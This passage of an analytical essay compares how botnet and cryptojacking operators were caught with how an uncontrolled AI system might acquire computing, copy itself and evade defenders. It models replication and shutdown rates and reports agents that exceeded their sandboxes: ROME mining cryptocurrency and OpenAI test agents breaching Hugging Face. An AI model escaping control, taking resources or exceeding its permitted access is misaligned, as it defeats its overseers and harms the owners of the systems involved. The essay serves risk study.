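Six of the seven cases involve something that drew attention, though in different ways. Jha chose to attack a journalist who identifies cybercriminals. Kaye's attack had an effect he apparently didn't intend. The Mykolaiv suspect doesn't seem to have provoked anybody, and the number of accounts he allegedly took probably gave him away.

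There is also good evidence of carelessness. If the accounts of Netkairo and the Ottawa man are right, both knew they should hide their addresses but didn't always do so.

Ignorance is harder to find, partly because it leaves the same traces as carelessness. An investigator who finds a suspect's home address in a server's records can't tell from it whether he had never heard of a VPN or forgot to switch it on. Investigators can tell the difference in Netkairo's case only because they learned a good deal about his habits. The SmokeLoader customers are the most likely example of people who ended up in custody because of a gap in their knowledge. They probably didn't know enough about the market, specifically what their supplier kept on file.

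These seven cases probably make attracting attention look more important than it was. Three of them are well documented because Krebs investigated the people involved, and he had personal reasons to pursue two of those three. If an operator provoked nobody and police traced him through one routine payment record, the case would get less coverage.

Even so, each mistake that led to arrest either linked the activity to a particular person or gave someone a reason to look for that link. A wrong password does neither, because it only causes a failed login on a machine the operator has no connection with. A payment or an address can stay in a company's records for years. Police arrested Parks 32 months after he had stopped mining.

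### Small chances that add up

The honeypot figures allow the same calculation as for the invented student with 500 stolen passwords, but with a measured success rate. For *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At the *HoneyWin* success rate of 0.03 percent, 1,000 attempts have about a 26 percent chance of yielding at least one machine, and 10,000 attempts have a 95 percent chance. On average, 10,000 attempts would yield three machines and 9,997 failures, and each failure would take a program a fraction of a second.

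The same formula describes the risk of arrest if *p* is the chance of making an identifying mistake in a given month and *n* is the number of months. Nobody has measured *p*, so suppose it is 1 percent.

| Time active | Chance of at least one identifying mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 11% |
| 3 years | 30% |
| 5 years | 45% |
| 10 years | 70% |

At a monthly risk of 1 percent, about 6 percent of operators would last the 23 years that Sality ran. Its operator may have been lucky, but it's more likely that his monthly risk was lower or that living in Russia protected him from the consequences of his mistakes.

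At the British rate of one prosecution for every 4,300 to 13,000 offences, the same formula shows that someone who committed 1,500 offences would have an 11 to 29 percent chance of being prosecuted at least once. That is a substantial risk, even though each offence is almost certain to go unpunished.

The login attempts are unlikely to be independent. Ten thousand guesses against one machine all fail if its password is not on the intruder's list. Successes also come in groups, because intruders who find a password reuse it or pass it on. In the harder round of Barron and Nikiforakis's experiment, 175 of the 431 addresses that got in did so after five or fewer failures, apparently because somebody else had already found the password. More than 90 percent of those 175 ran commands, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the addresses that had guessed the password. Some of the 359 successes in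 *HoneyWin* may also be repeat visits.

A few attackers can also account for most of the activity. In *Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots* (2022), an address connected to the cloud decoys 76 times on average, but the median was two, and ten addresses made over half of all connections. An average success rate is therefore an unreliable guide to how a beginner with a poor password list would do.

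Operators also differ in their monthly risk of making an identifying mistake. If half of them ran a 2 percent risk each month and the other half none, the average in the first month would still be 1 percent. But after five years about 35 percent of all operators would have made one, compared with 45 percent if everyone ran a 1 percent risk, because the careful half would never make one.

The months are not independent, because a mistake may not harm the operator until somebody looks for it. The Ottawa suspect allegedly had forum accounts going back to 2015, and for years nobody had much reason to connect them with a name. After Kimwolf's operator attacked Krebs and Brundage, mistakes from any of those years could help identify him.

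## Do these cases carry over to an AI system?

Every operator described so far was a person with a name that police could discover and a limited number of hours to work each day. An AI system outside its developers' control would have neither limitation. But it would lack a bank account and years of practice, and unlike these people, it would need a computer to exist.

### Why an AI system might succeed

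*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), published by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, describes how AI agents outside human control could obtain money and computing on a large scale and use them to run more copies of themselves. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to this, and thought the authorities would find it hard to shut down agents running on many hidden clusters of computers.

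Several facts from the history of botnets and stolen accounts support the view that an AI system could obtain computing power in these ways. The Spanish gang behind Mariposa controlled around a million PCs with little programming skill. Operators failed constantly but seldom faced serious consequences, and the large operations with known dates typically ran for about four years before anyone disrupted them. An AI system that programs better than the gang did and never tires would seem to start from a stronger position.

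An AI system would also have several methods to choose from, and only one would have to work. It could steal logins, open accounts by fraud, hijack PCs, or earn money and rent machines like any other customer. Stolen cloud logins probably suit an AI system better than most methods, because they can be used entirely by computer, with no seller, delivery address or meeting. But the provider can close the account as soon as it notices the misuse.

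Clymer, Wijk and Barnes disagreed about whether weak agents would ever acquire 10,000 top-end AI chips. Renting 10,000 H100s at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year. Parks took $3.5 million worth of computing in eight months, so matching that would take about 33 people stealing at his rate. Cryptojackers mined about $560,000 worth of coins in May 2018, enough to rent fewer than 400 such chips for the month. Agents would have to obtain far more than these criminals did, or pay for their computing through more profitable crimes or legitimate work.

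Even 10,000 H100s would be less than 1 percent of the capacity projected for Colossus 2. Critics of the threat model argue that a rogue system would fall behind, because developers would keep training better models with far more computing power, and some of those models would help defenders. Supporters answer that developers might slow down if misalignment proved to be a serious problem, which would give uncontrolled copies time to catch up. The critics reply that governments able to enforce a slowdown could also restrict who gets AI chips. It is plausible that governments could restrict large orders of new chips, but controlling the many chips already in private hands would be much harder.

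### Why it might not last

Netkairo lost his whole botnet in December 2009 but regained much of it within weeks by bribing somebody. A human criminal who loses an operation may still be able to start another, but an AI system that lost all its machines would stop running and could do nothing to recover unless a copy survived elsewhere.

The system would also need a steady supply of computing to keep running. Sality's operator could leave his botnet to spread by itself, and his food and rent didn't depend on how many machines it had. An early rogue system might stop because it couldn't cover its costs, perhaps without doing much damage.

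A simple model shows what it would take to keep going. Suppose a copy gains enough computing to start new copies at a rate *g* per week, and defenders or accidents shut copies down at a rate *l* per week. The number of copies grows, on average, if *g* is larger than *l*. But a small group can still die out through bad luck. Let *q* be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to that copy is either a shutdown, with probability *l*/(*g* + *l*), or the start of a second copy, after which both lines have to disappear. So

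*q* = *l*/(*g* + *l*) + *g*/(*g* + *l*) × *q*².

When *g* is larger than *l*, a single copy dies out with probability *q* = *l*/*g*. If *n* copies succeed or fail independently, they all die out with probability (*l*/*g*)^*n*.

| New copies per 100 each week | Shutdowns per 100 each week | What 100 copies become in a year | Chance that ten copies eventually die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | About 59 | Certain |
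| 5 | 3 | About 280 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 3 | About 3,400 | Under 0.001% |
| 10 | 12 | About 35 | Certain |

These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for an AI system. The first two rows show that a small difference in the rate of copying can decide whether a system spreads. A system that gains two copies a week for every hundred eventually dies out, while one that gains five nearly triples within a year. If several early systems died out, that would be only weak evidence that a slightly better one would too.

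Besides growing, the system would have to keep pursuing roughly the same aims as its copies changed, and withstand its developers, who know more about it than anyone else does. Some malware has contained an off switch. In 2017 a researcher stopped much of the spread of WannaCry, a worm that had reached computers around the world, by registering a domain name that the program checked before running. A system that survived all this might still only linger, as Sality did in its last years.

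### Book knowledge and practice

A large language model has read more about computers than any of the criminals had, which helps because some of what operators needed was public. Police say, for example, that the suspect from Poltava used public sources to find weaknesses in hosting companies' systems. Models can also apply what they have read. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that models completed 9 percent of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in late 2023 and 50 percent by 2025. It also reports that in 2025 it tested the first model able to complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years of experience.

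Lack of practice is a disadvantage for an AI system, but a smaller one than might be expected, because developers now give their models a good deal of practice. *Let It Flow* describes how ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on its developers' servers, learned from more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. Some recordings included mistakes and their corrections, so that the model would learn to recover from errors. The developers also simulated an online shop and a billing system, with other language models playing the users.

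That is more practice than a teenager attacking Minecraft servers could fit into several years, but it teaches different things. The developers checked that their simulations gave correct results, whereas a seller on a criminal forum may take the money and disappear. The booter operators learned what hosting companies would tolerate when those companies shut down their servers. An AI system could learn the same way, but only by dealing with real companies, where people can see its mistakes.

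An AI system would also have to keep what it learned from its failures. A person who loses a server still knows what went wrong, but an AI copy that loses the machine it runs on loses that knowledge too, unless it has already sent a record to another copy.

Inexperience matters most when the operator has to deal with other criminals or judge what investigators can see. Someone who uses a stolen login for his own purposes needs no supplier or customers, so an AI system that did the same could avoid many of the dealings that would put it at a disadvantage. It would still have to judge how much it could use the account before the owner noticed.

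### Many fast copies

Speed is an advantage when defenders are slow to react. If the owner of a cloud account needs a day to close it, an operator who works ten times as fast can do ten times as much before then. Criminals already have programs that guess passwords and look for exposed keys, so an AI system would add little speed to those tasks. It would add more to work that used to require a person's attention, such as reading an error message or answering a provider's questions, all of which Parks had to do himself.

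Copying an AI system increases the risk of being identified, because every copy can make a mistake. An earlier calculation assumed that an operator had a 1 percent chance each month of making a mistake that identified him. If 100 copies each ran that risk, the chance that at least one of them made such a mistake within a month would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The group would run as much risk in a month as one equally careful person would in a little over eight years.

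A large model also takes much longer to copy than a worm. Llama 3 405B is 810 gigabytes and would take nine hours to send over a connection of 200 megabits per second, while a few megabytes of malware would take a fraction of a second. A developer or cloud company is more likely to notice the larger transfer, although the AI system would have to make it only once for each new place where it ran a full copy.

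Copies of the same model also have the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of lacking a fact that a copy needs to avoid being caught early. If ten operators each had that chance independently, the probability that all ten would fail is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. Ten copies of one model either all have the fact or all lack it, so that probability rises to 50 percent. The table's figure of 0.6 percent assumes that operators fail independently, so it would be far too low here.

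Giving copies of the AI system different instructions would make them behave differently, but it would not give them a fact that none of them knew. They would have to learn it from copies that failed and reported why.

Criminals also had shared weaknesses. Every copy of Butterfly Bot sold had a licence tied to the seller's records, and all of Sality's bots accepted defenders' machines as fellow bots. In both cases, anyone who understood one copy of the software learned something about all of them. Copies of an AI system would share their judgement as well as their code, so shared errors are a greater danger to it than to a group of human criminals.

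### Nobody to arrest

An AI system cannot be imprisoned. Payments and addresses like those that led police to Netkairo and Parks would instead lead to a rented machine or a wallet that no person controls. Police could still seize the money or have the machine switched off, but the system's other copies would remain. This favours the AI system, because the mistakes that were hardest for the criminals to recover from were those that revealed their names.

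But identifying the model could do comparable damage. Its developers would normally have the same model in their laboratory and could test it in one situation after another, which the police could never do with Netkairo. What they learned would apply to every copy that hadn't changed much since it left. If the system had not copied its own parameters and instead relied on stolen access to a paid service, as the customers of LLMjackers do, the provider could cut it off.

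The system might also need human helpers, because banks open accounts for people and companies, and someone has to receive hardware and plug it in. Cryptocurrency removes the need for a bank account, but not for someone to handle the hardware. The police can arrest these helpers, who may then give information in exchange for a lighter sentence. An AI system that used only stolen accounts would avoid this risk, but would depend entirely on machines that other people could turn off.

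The need for particular hardware is a clearer disadvantage. Unlike mining software, a large model needs many good graphics cards or a data centre, and few machines in the botnets described here would suit it. Suitable machines belong disproportionately to cloud companies and their customers, who pay a lot for them and have more reason than the owner of a TV box to check how they are used. Better small models would reduce this disadvantage, because a system that fitted on one gaming card could run on many more of the world's computers.

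### Defenders in a hurry

Sality survived for 23 years partly because nobody had made enough effort to stop it. The company that built a rogue AI system would presumably treat it as an emergency, as would other developers and several governments. Some of those governments might cooperate more than they do against ordinary criminals. A country that tolerates hackers as long as they attack foreigners has less reason to tolerate a system that could attack anyone.

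As a rough estimate, if greater urgency made defenders ten times as fast, the median time before a disruption would fall from four years to about five months, which is how long Kimwolf lasted. The chance of a disruption within a year would rise from 16 percent to 1 − 2^(−10/4), or about 82 percent. Even in five months, a system that gained ten copies per hundred each week and lost three would more than quadruple its number of copies.

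But defenders would hurry only once they knew they were dealing with an AI system. Until then, they would give it the same attention they usually give miners. A company whose cloud bill has risen would probably suspect an ordinary thief, and mining traffic looks much the same whoever started it.

### An agent that mined for itself

ROME's developers took some time to recognise what they were dealing with, even though the agent was running on their own servers. According to *Let It Flow*, severe firewall alerts eventually led them to it. The alerts covered several kinds of activity, including attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that resembled mining. The team's training measurements had given no earlier warning.

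The suspicious traffic came at irregular intervals, but always while the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had also opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened human supervision.

The system that ran the agent's tasks was supposed to confine each one and limit its network access. The agent went beyond those limits, and the firewall, a separate layer of protection, detected its actions. This supports the expectation of visible failure where there are several layers of monitoring. It is weaker evidence about the stolen accounts and hijacked PCs in the earlier cases, whose owners often had only one layer or none.

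ROME was not an especially powerful system. It solved 57 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, and it only rivalled the larger models its developers compared it with. So a model did not need to be among the best to start mining on processors within its reach. The developers' account gives no figures for how many processors ROME diverted, for how long, or how much it earned, so we can't compare it with a human cryptojacker.

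The agent's reasons are also unclear. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That is, they think the agent came to use such actions as a means to an end. But they also say that the tasks did not require mining, and it is hard to see how coins would have helped. The agent may have repeated something it had picked up from other people's code and command sessions, without any plan to gain resources. If so, the case shows that an agent can start such an activity, but not that it could deliberately keep it going for months.

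After the discovery, the developers searched the logs of their whole dataset for similar behaviour. They built tasks with hidden temptations, such as changing protected system files as a shortcut, and paired them with examples of an agent completing the work safely. They planned to use these examples in later training. If an AI system fails while its developers still control it, they may change its aims, whereas a human criminal who fails keeps his aims and may try again.

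Security monitoring also exposed the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but this time the victim did the monitoring. Agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the attack from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so probably about four days after it began. The company used language models to sort its security alerts, which helped its staff pick out the intrusion. They recognised the work of an autonomous agent but did not know which model was behind it. Forlini reports that OpenAI's employees began to see signs that the agents had left their test environment only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged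 its models' role on 21 July. Fortune (2026) says OpenAI took an entire week to realise that its agents were running the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers can also test the necessary skills directly. *RepliBench*, a benchmark from the AI Security Institute, has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four abilities that a model would need to spread by itself: obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out of storage, running them on other computers, and remaining there for a long time. The researchers tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, but the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

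The AI Security Institute has since reported that, in the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining computing and money but struggled to install themselves on the new computers and keep their access. The criminal cases show a similar pattern. Buying a miner or starting a booter was easy, but keeping it running wore people out. A model that could get computing but not keep it would resemble a beginner who mines on a stolen account for a few days and then loses it.

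These results probably understate current ability, because the best models have improved a good deal since. The order of difficulty may hold up better, because keeping a system running for months requires many correct decisions in a row, while opening an account can succeed on a single lucky try.

The tests also have limits that newer models would not remove. The AI Security Institute runs them in a closed environment and, where possible, uses simulated versions of services such as payment companies and cloud providers. A simulated cloud provider has no staff who might question why a training company needs thousands of processors. The tests can therefore measure general skill fairly well, but they measure knowledge of particular targets, criminal markets or investigators much less well. These gaps would tend to make models look more capable than they would be outside the tests. But a tester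 may not know how to get the best work out of a model, which would make it look less capable than it is.

The institute tests the components of self-replication separately, not the whole process. If a model can't complete one component, that is good evidence that it can't replicate by the route the testers had in mind. But the institute cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked.

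Suppose a model succeeds at each of the four abilities 80 percent of the time. With one try at each, it completes the whole process with probability 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. With three independent tries, its chance of success at each one rises to 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2 percent, and its chance of completing the whole process rises to about 97 percent. We can't determine from the tests which figure is closer to the real-world success rate, because a failed attempt in a closed environment doesn't alert a bank, a cloud company or the police.
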